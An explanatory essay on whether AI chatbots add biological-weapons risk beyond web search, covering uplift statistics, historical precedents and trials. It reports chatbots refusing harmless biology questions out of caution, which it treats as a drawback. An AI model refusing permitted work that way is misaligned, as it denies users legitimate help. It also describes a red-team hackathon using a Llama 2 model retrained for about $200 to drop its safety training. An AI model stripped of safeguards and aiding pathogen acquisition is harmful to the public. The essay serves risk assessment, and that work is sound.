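# Is it already on Google? Search engines as the baseline for judging whether AI raises the risk of biological weapons

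## What the argument claims and how uplift is measured

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from very large collections of text and can then answer questions in ordinary language. Since 2023, biosecurity researchers, AI companies and legislators have disagreed about whether these models make it easier to build a biological weapon. A common reply to the worry that they do is that the same information is already online and can be found with a search engine, which takes a few words and returns a ranked list of existing web pages. This is the availability argument, the claim that AI adds no risk where people can find the same information without it.

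It usually comes in a single sentence. The sceptics in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) hold that chatbots present information that is already on the internet. A Google spokesperson told the newspaper that the company's biologists had reviewed some worrying conversations with an earlier Gemini model and judged the contents public and harmless. OpenAI's spokesperson said something similar about a physician whom police in Gujarat, India, had arrested on suspicion of plotting an attack: going by public reports, he had looked for information already accessible online. (The lead investigator said the man had used both ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches, so even "he could have googled it" is less clear than it used to be.)

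### The premises

All of these statements may be true. To get from them to "the AI added no risk", though, one has to believe five things about a particular person who means harm:

1. The information is public.
2. This person could find it.
3. This person could recognise the correct version among the mistaken, outdated and invented ones.
4. This person could put the pieces together.
5. This person would gain nothing further from an AI.

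The first of these is about the internet and the others are about the person, so the first can be true while any of the others is false. For example, governments publish all of their tax law, but people still pay accountants, who work from the same published rules and often save their clients money and help them avoid mistakes.

Experts have questioned each of the later premises. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot before release, told The New York Times that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A search engine is little help to users who do not know what to ask. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, sees a stark difference between typing one question to get a synthesis and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself", as he put it in Transformer's *How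 worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. These are experts' impressions, not measurements, but they show where the argument needs more support than the fact that the information is on Google.

The availability argument can also be sound for one person and unsound for another, even when the same information is online for both. A practising virologist finds, checks and combines technical sources for a living, so the argument holds for her unless an AI offers something more, such as speed or a second opinion. It may not hold for a novice, meaning a person with little or no laboratory experience, who may fail at the search itself.

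Search engines deliver only explicit knowledge, which is knowledge that someone has written down or could readily put into words. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, or that nobody has written down, and people usually learn it by practice or from a colleague. If a project fails because it lacks tacit knowledge, the public availability of the written part matters less than either side tends to assume.

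### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

The availability argument is counterfactual. It compares what happens with the AI to what would have happened without it, which is the right comparison. Someone who shows only that a chatbot produced an alarming paragraph, or only that the paragraph also exists on a website, has not shown whether the chatbot added anything.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. The baseline is what people could do without the AI in question. To measure uplift, researchers can run a randomised trial, in which they assign volunteers to groups at random so that, apart from the AI, the groups differ only by chance. One group gets the AI. The other, the internet-only group, may use search engines and websites but no AI models. Active Site, a non-profit, set up a laboratory study of this kind with 153 novices, which Transformer reported in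 February 2026.

Let p0 be the share of the internet-only group who succeed, and p1 the share of the AI group who succeed. There are two common ways to state uplift:

- as a difference, p1 − p0
- as a ratio, p1 / p0

Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed with the internet and 15 of 100 with AI. The difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. Both figures are correct, but they can give readers quite different impressions.

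| Succeed with the internet | Succeed with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 15 in 100 | 5 percentage points | 1.5 |
| 60 in 100 | 90 in 100 | 30 percentage points | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.002 percentage points | 3 |

The last row has the largest ratio and by far the smallest difference. When the base rate (the share who succeed without AI) is tiny, two extra successes per 100,000 people can triple it. "AI triples the chance of success" and "AI leaves 99,997 people in 100,000 failing" describe the same result. If nobody in the internet-only group succeeds, the ratio is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

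A large ratio can matter even when the difference in success rates is tiny, because biological attacks are rare but could do enormous harm. The New York Times counts a few dozen since 1970, all fairly small, while an effective weapon could kill millions. If 1,000 people each made one attempt at the success rates in the last row, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.01 to 0.03. If a successful attack killed a million people, that increase of 0.02 would mean 20,000 additional expected deaths. These inputs are made up, but the calculation requires the number of attempts and the harm per success as well as the two success rates, and a trial provides only the success rates.

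Chance also affects trial results. If 10 of 100 people succeed without the AI and 15 of 100 succeed with it, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −4 to +14 percentage points, so the AI may have had no effect or even made people perform somewhat worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 15%, researchers would need nearly 700 people per group. A finding of no significant uplift therefore falls well short of showing that there is none.

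Marginal risk, the broader concept, is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the term to open models, whose weights (the numbers that make the model work) anyone can download. They compare these models with closed ones or with older technology such as web search, and they ask anyone who claims a risk of misuse to do six things: name the threat and who would carry it out, describe the risk that exists without the model, describe existing defences, give evidence of what the model adds, consider how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and state the assumptions.

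Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse against this standard and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study among them addressed neither the risk that existed without open models nor the evidence that open models added to it. They note that such gaps do not make a study wrong, but leave it insufficient on its own to show an increase in risk. A missing comparison is also not evidence that open models add no risk. Kapoor and colleagues also use biosecurity to explain why researchers disagree. One researcher notes that open models give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, another notes that the information is already public, and they reach opposite conclusions because neither has stated the marginal risk.

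Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere", but most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. "Cheap and accessible" is a stricter test than "public", because a novice may need weeks to find and understand a public fact in an obscure thesis.

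### From bomb manuals to chatbots

The argument is older than chatbots. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet, and in May a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Mayhem Manuals and the Internet". Frank Tuerkheimer, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, opposed a ban. *Closing the Barn Door after the Genie Is out of the Bag* (Easton, 1995) recounts that he brought pages from an encyclopaedia and a list of books he had gathered from his university's libraries in a single day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution*, he added that terrorists would probably prefer the library, because on the internet someone might trace them. Senator Dianne Feinstein still wanted a ban, saying, "This isn't a remote book hidden on the back shelf of a library."

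Easton, a legal scholar who shared Tuerkheimer's view, proposed a "futility principle" for American free-speech law, under which courts should presume against suppressing speech if the same audience can get it elsewhere, since suppression would then be futile. The words "same audience" assume that the person in question could find the material. Feinstein was attacking this premise, which the everyday version of the argument leaves out. Easton asked whether a ban would achieve anything, whereas the dispute over chatbots is first about whether the new source adds anything. Someone can think that a chatbot adds risk and still think a given restriction pointless.

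Congress dropped Feinstein's ban from the 1996 anti-terrorism law and ordered a study instead. The US Department of Justice (1997) found support for both her view and Tuerkheimer's. Anyone could easily get detailed instructions. A cursory search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications, and a single website listed more than 110 texts. Yet circumstantial evidence suggested that defendants in a number of crimes had relied on such material, and one bombing suspect admitted to copying a device from a magazine article. So information can be public and still contribute to crimes. But the department had no baseline. Finding a manual in a suspect's house suggests that he used it, but doesn't show whether he would have failed without it, or whether online copies had helped anyone whom the library would not have.

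Congress passed a law after attempts in three successive Congresses. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the law makes it a crime to teach or distribute bomb-making instructions with the intent that someone use them in a federal crime of violence, or to give them to someone known to have that intent. The offence depends on what the distributor intends or knows, not on whether the information was already public, so Congress passed the law without settling whether easy access adds risk.

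Chatbots revived the question in 2023. In July Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that certain steps in making biological weapons involve "knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks". The Washington Times (2023) reported that he also said the AI tools of the day could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", and might fill in all of them within two to three years. Amodei was denying the first premise, which Feinstein had never done in the case of bombs. Later that year Tristan Harris criticised Meta's language model in front of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, at a closed-door forum for Congress, according to *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*, published by Harris's own organisation, the Center for Humane Technology. In Transformer's summary, the early sceptics answered that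 language models could not give bad actors any knowledge that search engines did not already offer.

### Three positions

People who work on the question now hold some mixture of three views. The first is that the availability argument is roughly right and AI adds little to what anyone can already find. The second is that an AI assistant does more than a search engine because it selects, explains, combines and corrects, which can help people who would be stuck with only a list of links. The third is that laboratory skill is the obstacle, so better information from any source does not help a novice much.

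Sceptics often make the argument from availability and the argument from skill together, but they are separate claims. If a trial showed that people with AI write far better plans than people with a search engine, that would weaken the argument from availability. Someone who thinks skill is the obstacle could accept the result and still ask whether any of those people can carry out their plan. The argument from skill would be weakened if AI proved good at coaching people through practical work, even if every sentence of the coaching were already on the internet.

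Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether a search engine alone is the right baseline, when people also have textbooks, colleagues and last year's AI models. The second is what trials comparing AI with internet search have found, both on paper and in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle physical biological materials). The third is how much the chance of a successful attack changes if AI helps with some of the steps but not others.

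## The case that AI adds little to what anyone can already find

Sceptics argue that a language model learns largely from published text, so most of the biology it can explain is also in a journal, a textbook or a web page. Societies have long let libraries lend microbiology textbooks, universities teach laboratory skills to anyone who enrols, and search engines index journals, although an attacker could use any of them. Paper and electric light are also useful in a weapons laboratory, and nobody would restrict them for that reason. If a chatbot is another such general-purpose tool, people who want to restrict it should first show that it gives attackers something they did not already have.

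Restrictions also have drawbacks. The New York Times reports sceptics' concern that limits on what AI models can do in biology might stifle lifesaving work such as drug discovery. Its example is the protein-structure model for which Google scientists shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, but that is a specialised tool, and a rule about chatbot answers would not have affected it. A more everyday drawback is that cautious chatbots refuse legitimate questions from students and researchers.

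Restrictions would do more harm if they took away open models. Kapoor and colleagues describe the benefits that society would lose. Scientists can inspect open models and repeat one another's experiments, organisations in healthcare or finance can run them without sending confidential data to an AI company, and other developers can adapt them to new uses, including languages that the original developer served badly. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that developers of open models can do little to monitor how people use them, so a law holding developers responsible for every later use would be hard or impossible to obey.

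So the drawbacks are fairly certain, but the benefit is a conjecture until someone measures it. In 2023, very little of the published work on chatbots and biological weapons had tried to do so.

### A hackathon without an internet-only group

One experiment from that year shows what sceptics object to. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, describe a hackathon, a short event at which people work intensively on one problem. They recruited 17 people from the Boston area, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to play would-be bioterrorists trying to obtain a historical pandemic virus. (They chose one that would be unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today.)

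The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. One kept Meta's safety training, while the other, called "Spicy", had been retrained by other developers to answer without restrictions. Participants could also search the web for papers and other material that the chatbots could not supply.

The ordinary version refused almost all of the malicious requests, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. Gopal and colleagues then compared the chat logs with a private checklist of what someone would need to know for several possible routes. After one to three hours, no participant had all the information for any route, though one came very close. Several had learned that the project would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills. The researchers then asked the Spicy model about the items participants had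 missed, and it could supply each one if they asked the right question. In their own tests, it could take a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, no matter how good the safeguards were at release. Retraining Llama 2 into the Spicy version had cost about $200, compared with the millions of dollars spent training the original.

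Critics replied online that the hackathon had no internet-only group. It compared a model that refuses with a model that answers, so it measured how much the safeguards had been holding back but could not measure how much either model added to a search engine. In effect, it gives a rough estimate of p1 and none of p0. The researchers had themselves written that online resources and scientific publications contain enough to map out several routes.

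One critic offered a thought experiment in which nobody invents web search until 2020. Researchers in that world could hold the same hackathon with a search engine instead of the chatbot, and novices would be collecting alarming information within hours. Few people would conclude that society should ban search engines. This is a good argument against basing policy on the hackathon alone. But a search engine probably would have added something to what a novice could get from a library, so the thought experiment is a better argument for accepting some added risk than for believing there is none.

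A co-author of the hackathon paper answered the critics in the same online discussions. He said the paper should have made clearer that its main claim was about future models. He thought Llama 2 probably already helped more than a search engine, but he was unsure because it also misled people. He worried that later models would give easier access to the same public knowledge, and that a few hours with an unrestricted model might convince someone that a biological attack was feasible, leading more people to try. A model could do all of this without providing any information that isn't already on the internet.

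The reply saves the claim but leaves the experiment as weak evidence for it, because an uncontrolled test of a current model does little to establish a danger that lies in future ones. The claim then rests mostly on a forecast. It was safe to predict that models would become more capable, but researchers can learn whether the improvement adds much to a search engine only by giving some people the search engine alone. On whether chatbots encourage attempts, several participants did come away thinking that the project was feasible, but nobody checked whether an afternoon of searching would have given them the same impression.

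### Six steps for showing added risk

The hackathon paper is the biosecurity study that Kapoor and colleagues found incomplete when they applied their six-step framework for marginal risk. They adapted the framework from threat modelling, a practice in computer security in which analysts set out who might attack a system, how, and what already stands in the way. Their scores for the paper show what each step requires:

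1. Identify the threat, including the attacker's resources, since a lone individual and a state would go about it differently. The hackathon paper does this clearly: the threat is that people without training could obtain a pandemic pathogen.
2. Describe the existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues found no analysis of how the same person might attempt an attack with no open model at all.
3. Describe the existing defences. The paper gets partial credit, because it mentions the limited number of people with the right skills and the immunity that populations already have to historical viruses. It leaves out controls on buying materials, and does not assess how well any of the defences work.
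4. Give evidence of marginal risk, for example that a model gets people past an existing defence. Besides the missing comparison with the internet, the paper lacks evidence that closed models, which people might trick or retrain, would be any safer.
5. Consider how easily new defences could counter the added risk. The paper proposes legal liability and insurance, without evidence that either would be workable or effective.
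6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found no analysis of how models would improve, or of how far the internet could help the same attackers.

The last score seems a little harsh. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge that they are extrapolating from Llama 2 to better models, although they do little to examine the assumption. The missing second and fourth steps are more serious, because without them nobody can work out a difference.

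Under the sceptics' preferred framework, a model can add risk even if people could already do the same thing without it. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two other kinds of misuse. They judged the current marginal risk of open models to be low for finding security flaws in software, since attackers and defenders have long had automated tools for the job. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone willing to learn image-editing software had been able to fake such pictures for many years, but open models made the task much easier for non-experts and could produce images of specific people.

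Kapoor and colleagues also say that the framework is an incomplete guide to releasing a model, because it has no way to weigh the benefits of release against the added risk and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Liability, and why search engines escape it

Gopal and colleagues proposed that the law hold a model's makers responsible for all misuse that causes more than a set level of damage and results from the spread of the model's weights. Critics asked why AI companies should carry a liability that others do not. When a search leads someone to a published genome, nobody holds Google, the public agency that published the genome, or the internet provider liable. The proposal's reasoning could also extend liability to textbook authors.

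The comparison is a fair challenge, but search engines in the United States get their legal protection largely from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from most claims over what other people have written. That protection would apply whether or not the material was easy to find. A chatbot composes its own answer, so treating it the same way requires a further argument.

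A search company can remove a page from its results, and the developer of a closed model can change what it answers. Developers of open models have no such control once they have released the weights. Kapoor and colleagues see this as a reason not to hold developers responsible for later use, which would be unfair because they would have no way to comply. Gopal and colleagues accept the same facts but see them as the reason to impose liability, since the decision to release is the last one the developer controls.

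Supporters of liability add that insurance would separate safe models from dangerous ones. If good tests showed that a model added little risk, cover would be cheap and the developer could release it. But insurers would need an estimate of marginal risk, and at the time they would have been guessing, like everyone else, about an event with almost no history of claims.

### What a 2024 review found missing

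A year later, sceptics could point to some results as well as gaps in the evidence. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues) reviewed the public evidence. Kapoor and Bommasani co-wrote it with others, including employees of Cohere and Mistral, two companies that build language models.

The review covered four studies of whether language models help people to gather information and plan an attack. The earliest, from 2023, involved only a few small groups of students and had no internet-only group for comparison. Trials by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI did include such groups, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but, according to Peppin and colleagues, did not specify how many people took part or how expert they were. RAND did not name the models it tested. One contractor,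 Gryphon Scientific, had worked on three of the four studies, so they were not fully independent.

Peppin and colleagues found a larger gap in the evidence on the steps of an attack that follow planning, such as acquiring materials, making the agent and releasing it. They knew of no empirical study that connected these steps with better access to information. Much of the literature also came from computer science and seldom cited the older research on managing biological risks.

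They also examined specialised AI tools for biology, including models that predict or design proteins, and judged the danger limited because the tools performed unevenly and lacked data. The argument that the information is already available applies less here, because a new design that worked would not already be on the internet.

They concluded that access to information through the language models of the day "does not meaningfully increase" the risk that someone could plan and carry out an attack, compared with having the internet. They quoted the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which had reached a similar view in January 2024, arguing that the models provided no information beyond what was already online.

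This claim goes further than a few small trials allow, and Peppin and colleagues themselves criticised the studies for their size and methods. Their summary also says that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, although they list the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. The weaker claim that nobody has shown current models add much would have been well supported.

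Peppin and colleagues warned readers against taking the review as a dismissal of the risk, which they said "would be irresponsible", and called for continual reassessment as models improved. The models in those four studies included GPT-4 and Claude 3, and companies have replaced both several times since. The review is good evidence of how little researchers had established by the end of 2024, but anyone who cites it in 2026 to show that chatbots add nothing is applying it to models it did not cover.

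### The companies' replies in April 2026

By April 2026, AI companies were also arguing that the information was already available. Google made this argument in its reply to The New York Times about the Gemini conversations, and OpenAI made it in its reply about the physician in Gujarat.

Other replies in the same article make different claims. OpenAI said that one exchange did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". This is a claim about marginal risk, and supporting it would require a comparison. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and "giving someone what they'd need to act". Her point would hold even if the text appeared nowhere else. All three companies also said that the conversations lacked the detail needed to cause harm, which is a separate question from whether their contents were easy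 to find.

One weakness of Google's check is that its biologists reviewed finished conversations, and people who already have an answer know which terms to search for. They may confirm within minutes that a passage is public, even though a novice with only a vague aim would never have found it. To test whether a novice could find it, researchers would have to provide a search engine but not the answer.

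The companies do not always treat public information as safe to repeat, either. Google said that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests in the transcripts. Sanderford said that Anthropic refuses some harmless biology questions "out of an abundance of caution". Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The argument that the information is already available should apply best to scientists. That they used Claude anyway suggests that they at least found it convenient, but it does not show that they did anything with it that they could not have done without it.

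### Public, and findable by this person

The hackathon is some evidence that information can be public without being quick to find, although Gopal and colleagues did not design it to test this. Experts had mapped out several routes from public sources. The participants had web search and an unrestricted chatbot, but none of them could assemble everything for even one route in the one to three hours they had.

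A sceptic can rightly answer that a real attacker would have months, which changes what people should measure. Given enough time, a persistent novice might find most of what an expert can. The chatbot would then contribute by saving time and by keeping some people from giving up. Those effects could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how many would-be attackers would otherwise give up before reaching a harder obstacle. The same hackathon also partly supports the sceptic, because the 2023 chatbot did not close the gap between novices and experts, and participants lost considerable time to facts it invented.

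### Who has to show what

It is reasonable to expect evidence from people who propose a restriction, because otherwise the mere possibility of a catastrophe could justify closing libraries and biology departments. The difficulty is deciding how much evidence to require.

Suppose a restriction on AI did as much damage each year, through delayed research and refused questions, as 1,000 deaths, and the attack it might prevent would kill a million people. The restriction would be worth having if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. No trial with a few hundred volunteers could detect a change that small, or rule it out. A rule of "no restriction until a trial proves added risk" would therefore favour release almost regardless of the true risk. These numbers are invented, and a sceptic could reasonably object that anyone can invent a probability large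 enough to justify a ban. Both sides have to rely on estimates, and trials can make parts of those estimates less arbitrary.

How much evidence to require should also depend on whether a decision can be reversed. A company can quickly loosen a chatbot's refusals if they turn out to be pointless. A developer who holds back an open model can still release it later, though the delay is a drawback, but Kapoor and colleagues themselves describe the release of weights as irreversible. It is therefore much safer to wait for proof of harm before restricting a chatbot than before withholding a model's weights.

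Before release, only the developer and people it gives access to can test a model. It seems unfair to tell outside critics to prove added risk when a developer can run a trial without reporting how many people took part, as Peppin and colleagues found with Claude 3. It would be more workable for developers to run the comparison with an internet-only group and publish enough for others to check it, while those who want a restriction explain how the measured difference would change the chance of an attack. Kapoor and colleagues would add public funding for researchers independent of the developers.

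## The case that an AI assistant does more than a search engine

People who hold this view can accept that every fact in a chatbot's answer is on some website. They argue that a search engine leaves the user to turn a list of links into a usable answer, while an AI assistant does some of that work. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, wrote that language models, unlike search engines, can combine knowledge from many sources, explain it at a non-expert's level, and point out things the user did not know to ask about. He also called it an open question whether the models available that year taught users better than a search engine did.

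### The loaf that did not rise

Suppose a home baker's loaf comes out dense and flat. She searches for "bread didn't rise" and gets ten pages with different explanations: old yeast, hot water, salt, a cold kitchen, wholemeal flour, too little rising time or too much. Any of these may be the cause, and she has to work out which one applies to her loaf.

She could describe the loaf to an AI assistant instead. It might ask how warm her kitchen was and whether the dough had doubled in size before she baked it. She answers that the kitchen was about 16°C and that the dough had hardly grown after the hour given in the recipe. The assistant tells her that the yeast is probably fine, that dough rises much more slowly in a cool room, and that she should go by the size of the dough rather than the time. It adds that the wholemeal flour she mentioned in passing makes a denser loaf anyway. All of this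 information is in ordinary baking books.

The assistant has still saved her several kinds of work. First, she did not need to know the right term. Bakers call such dough "underproofed", and searching for that word finds much better pages than searching for "flat bread", which mostly finds recipes for flatbread. Search engines do handle a layperson's description well when many amateurs have written about the problem, as they have with bread. In a specialised science, specialists write most of the useful pages in their own terms, so the assistant's advantage should be larger.

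The assistant also chose between sources that disagree. Some baking pages warn that salt kills yeast, and others explain that a normal amount only slows it down. Someone who knows little about yeast has no good way to decide, and may trust the page that looks most professional. Getting one answer from the assistant saves her time if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, she doesn't see the disagreement that might have been her only warning.

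An AI assistant can also combine scattered facts. For example, the time a dough needs to rise depends on the temperature, the amount of yeast and the kind of flour. A baker using a search engine can look up each of these on a different page, but she first has to realise that they interact.

The assistant also fitted its answer to her kitchen, her flour and her wish to eat at six o'clock. The facts are already on Google, but nobody has published a page that applies them to her situation.

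Sandbrink gives a historical example of how much an unasked question can matter. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. One suggested reason is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, overlooked a basic distinction about the material he was working with. When Sandbrink asked ChatGPT about the subject in June 2023, it readily brought up the relevant point. But he already knew which mistake to look for, and he notes that the cult had other reasons for failing.

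Lastly, the assistant can diagnose a failure through conversation. Suppose a bad loaf has eight equally likely causes. If the baker tests one cause per loaf, she will need four or five loaves on average to find the right one. If each question the assistant asks rules out half of the remaining causes, three questions are enough. A good troubleshooting chart would do the same, if someone has published one for her problem. The saving matters more when each attempt takes weeks instead of an evening.

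A baking forum would ask her questions as well, although the answers might take a day. Someone planning an attack has good reason not to consult strangers. (AI companies also watch for misuse, so a chatbot is not a private adviser.)

### What Amodei and Anthropic claim

Dario Amodei has made the best-known version of this case, though his emphasis has changed since 2023, when he stressed knowledge that was missing from Google. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, based this claim on six months of work with biosecurity experts. He described the findings to senators only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered them private briefings. That is understandable, but outsiders cannot check which steps of weapon-making he meant or how hard anyone had searched for them. The Washington Times reported that he added at the hearing that the need for this knowledge was "one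 of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks".

The 2023 claim raises the question of how a model that learns mostly from published text could supply something that nobody can find on Google. Some of its training text may be hard to find with a search engine. The model may also supply a point that no single page contains but that a reader of several thousand pages could infer. A sceptic can fairly reply that the information was public all along, though no search would have returned a conclusion that had to be inferred.

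In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei replied to the sceptics of 2023 that it "was never true" that Google could provide everything. He says genomes are free to download, but certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how can't be obtained that way. He writes that by the end of 2023 language models were "clearly providing information beyond what Google could give for some steps". This is more confident than his July 2023 testimony, and he gives no measurements for it. The trials that Peppin and colleagues reviewed found no statistically significant uplift from models of about that time. His claim could still be true, because a model might help with a few steps without improving whole plans enough for a small trial to detect.

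The essay then puts more weight on assistance. Amodei's concern is "not merely fixed or static knowledge". He fears that a model could guide a person of average ability, over weeks or months, through a process that would otherwise go wrong, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The absolute increase depends on the starting likelihood. He concedes that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a process that takes months, even with an AI guiding them.

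Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) compares AI with the internet most directly. People who wanted weapons instructions once had to find pamphlets and later searched websites, and Anthropic expects them to ask AI next. It considers AI's potential "to act as a true assistant" new. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and a website cannot help in real time when an unfamiliar process goes wrong. A sufficiently advanced model might guide people to reliable information, supply know-how they could not otherwise get, and interpret their data on the spot.

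This describes what a model could do. As evidence that models are approaching this ability, Anthropic cites scores on a virology test and its own planning trial, in which people using Claude wrote better plans than a group with only the internet.

### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to observe such help in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four. Anyone with graduate-level training in science did not take part. Each group had an hour to use chatbots to get from an idea to a plan for acquiring an agent that could cause a pandemic. They could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions and could also use several other models.

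Soice and colleagues based their paper on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. They were alarmed by how far the students had got, and concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents.

The exercise cannot support a conclusion that strong. It had no internet-only group, as Sandbrink pointed out at the time. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so even within a group it is impossible to tell what came from the chatbot and what came from a search. Soice and colleagues themselves call it a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", and they did not keep detailed records.

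Adding a comparison would have been of limited help, because there were only three groups. If three more groups had used only search engines, the most striking result possible would have been for all the chatbot groups to succeed and all the search groups to fail. But if the chatbots made no difference and three of the six groups were simply better, random assignment would still put all three better groups on the chatbot side one time in 20.

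The exercise does show that people with no background in biology could collect, in an hour, an overview that worried experts. That was useful to know in 2023, and it gave researchers a reason to run proper trials.

### Questions that resist searching

If the sceptics are right that models only repeat what a search would find, experts with internet access should do well on any question a model can answer. The Virology Capabilities Test gives some evidence on this. SecureBio, the non-profit where Jasper Götting works, wrote the test's 322 questions on practical virology. SecureBio says they focus on troubleshooting laboratory experiments, that some include images, and that they leave out overtly hazardous material.

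SecureBio had three dozen leading experts answer portions of the test, and they averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026). Anthropic notes that the questions were within the experts' own specialities, and Transformer reports that the experts had internet access. The average is low partly because a test-taker has to pick all of the correct statements from a list. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so a blind guess would be right about 3% of the time.

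Models quickly surpassed the experts. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, more than any individual expert had scored. In June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* put that model at about 54%. Hindustan Times gives a range of 55% to 61% for the latest models. The figures depend on whether testers include the questions with images and on the software they connect to the model, so differences of a few points mean little. Models that anyone can download score nearly as high. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 52% for its open-weight model on the text-only questions.

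Götting and his colleagues were surprised that an AI model with no laboratory experience could do so well on questions about hands-on work. He told Transformer that people may call this knowledge tacit because they are "unable to hold all these disparate pieces of information" in their heads without years of experience. A model can draw on all of the pieces at once. If he is right, some of what virologists learn in the laboratory is also scattered across written sources, and a search engine is poorly suited to collecting it.

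This test is better evidence against the availability argument than anything from the MIT classroom. Experts know the vocabulary and can judge a source, but even with internet access they got most of the questions wrong. Some of the answers may still be online, and the experts might have found more of them with more time. But the test makes it hard to argue that a model is only a faster way to look things up.

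The test is much weaker evidence about what a novice could do. Every question describes the problem, and the experts who wrote the description had already noticed which details matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may miss those details or report the wrong ones. The test also supplies candidate answers, while a person in a laboratory has to act on whatever answer the model produces. Novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%, far below what the latest models score on their own.

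The model scored 54%, so it also got nearly half of these questions wrong. The questions are so hard that a model can outscore every expert on the test and still be an unreliable adviser.

Easier tests have become less informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most of the published multiple-choice tests in this area, with the virology test an exception. Once scores are that high, they no longer reflect further improvement in models. It was also never clear how well scores on any of these tests predicted how much a model would help a beginner.

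### Advice that the user cannot check

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, raises the main objection. According to Hindustan Times, she argues that users who need a model's help will not know when it is giving them bad advice. An expert would catch the mistake but needs the help less.

A novice using a search engine cannot tell which web pages are wrong either, so the objection does not show that an assistant adds nothing. But a wrong answer from a chatbot may do more damage than a wrong web page, because it is fluent, fits the user's question and appears without a competing answer beside it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that misleading answers can make users more confident while sending them down dead ends. Joe Torres, who helped run Active Site's laboratory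 study, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

How much a wrong diagnosis matters depends on how soon the user finds out. If the assistant wrongly attributes a baker's flat loaf to her yeast, she buys a new packet, bakes another flat loaf and reports back. She has lost an evening and ruled out one cause. In laboratory work the result may come weeks later, and a failure may have many possible causes besides the bad advice.

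A large medical trial suggests that the difficulty is real. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes how researchers gave nearly 1,300 online participants scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use a language model, while the others used whatever they normally would, such as an online search or their own judgement.

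People with the models made no better decisions than people without them, although the same models did well on standard tests of medical knowledge. The researchers found that users often did not know what information to give the model, and that small changes in the wording of a question produced very different answers. The answers also often mixed good advice with bad, and users struggled to tell which was which.

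Each of these limits something the baker's assistant was supposed to do. An assistant cannot adapt its answer to facts the user leaves out. If slight changes of wording change the answer, the user still needs to find the right words. And if the advice mixes good and bad, she still has to sort through it, much as she would with a page of search results.

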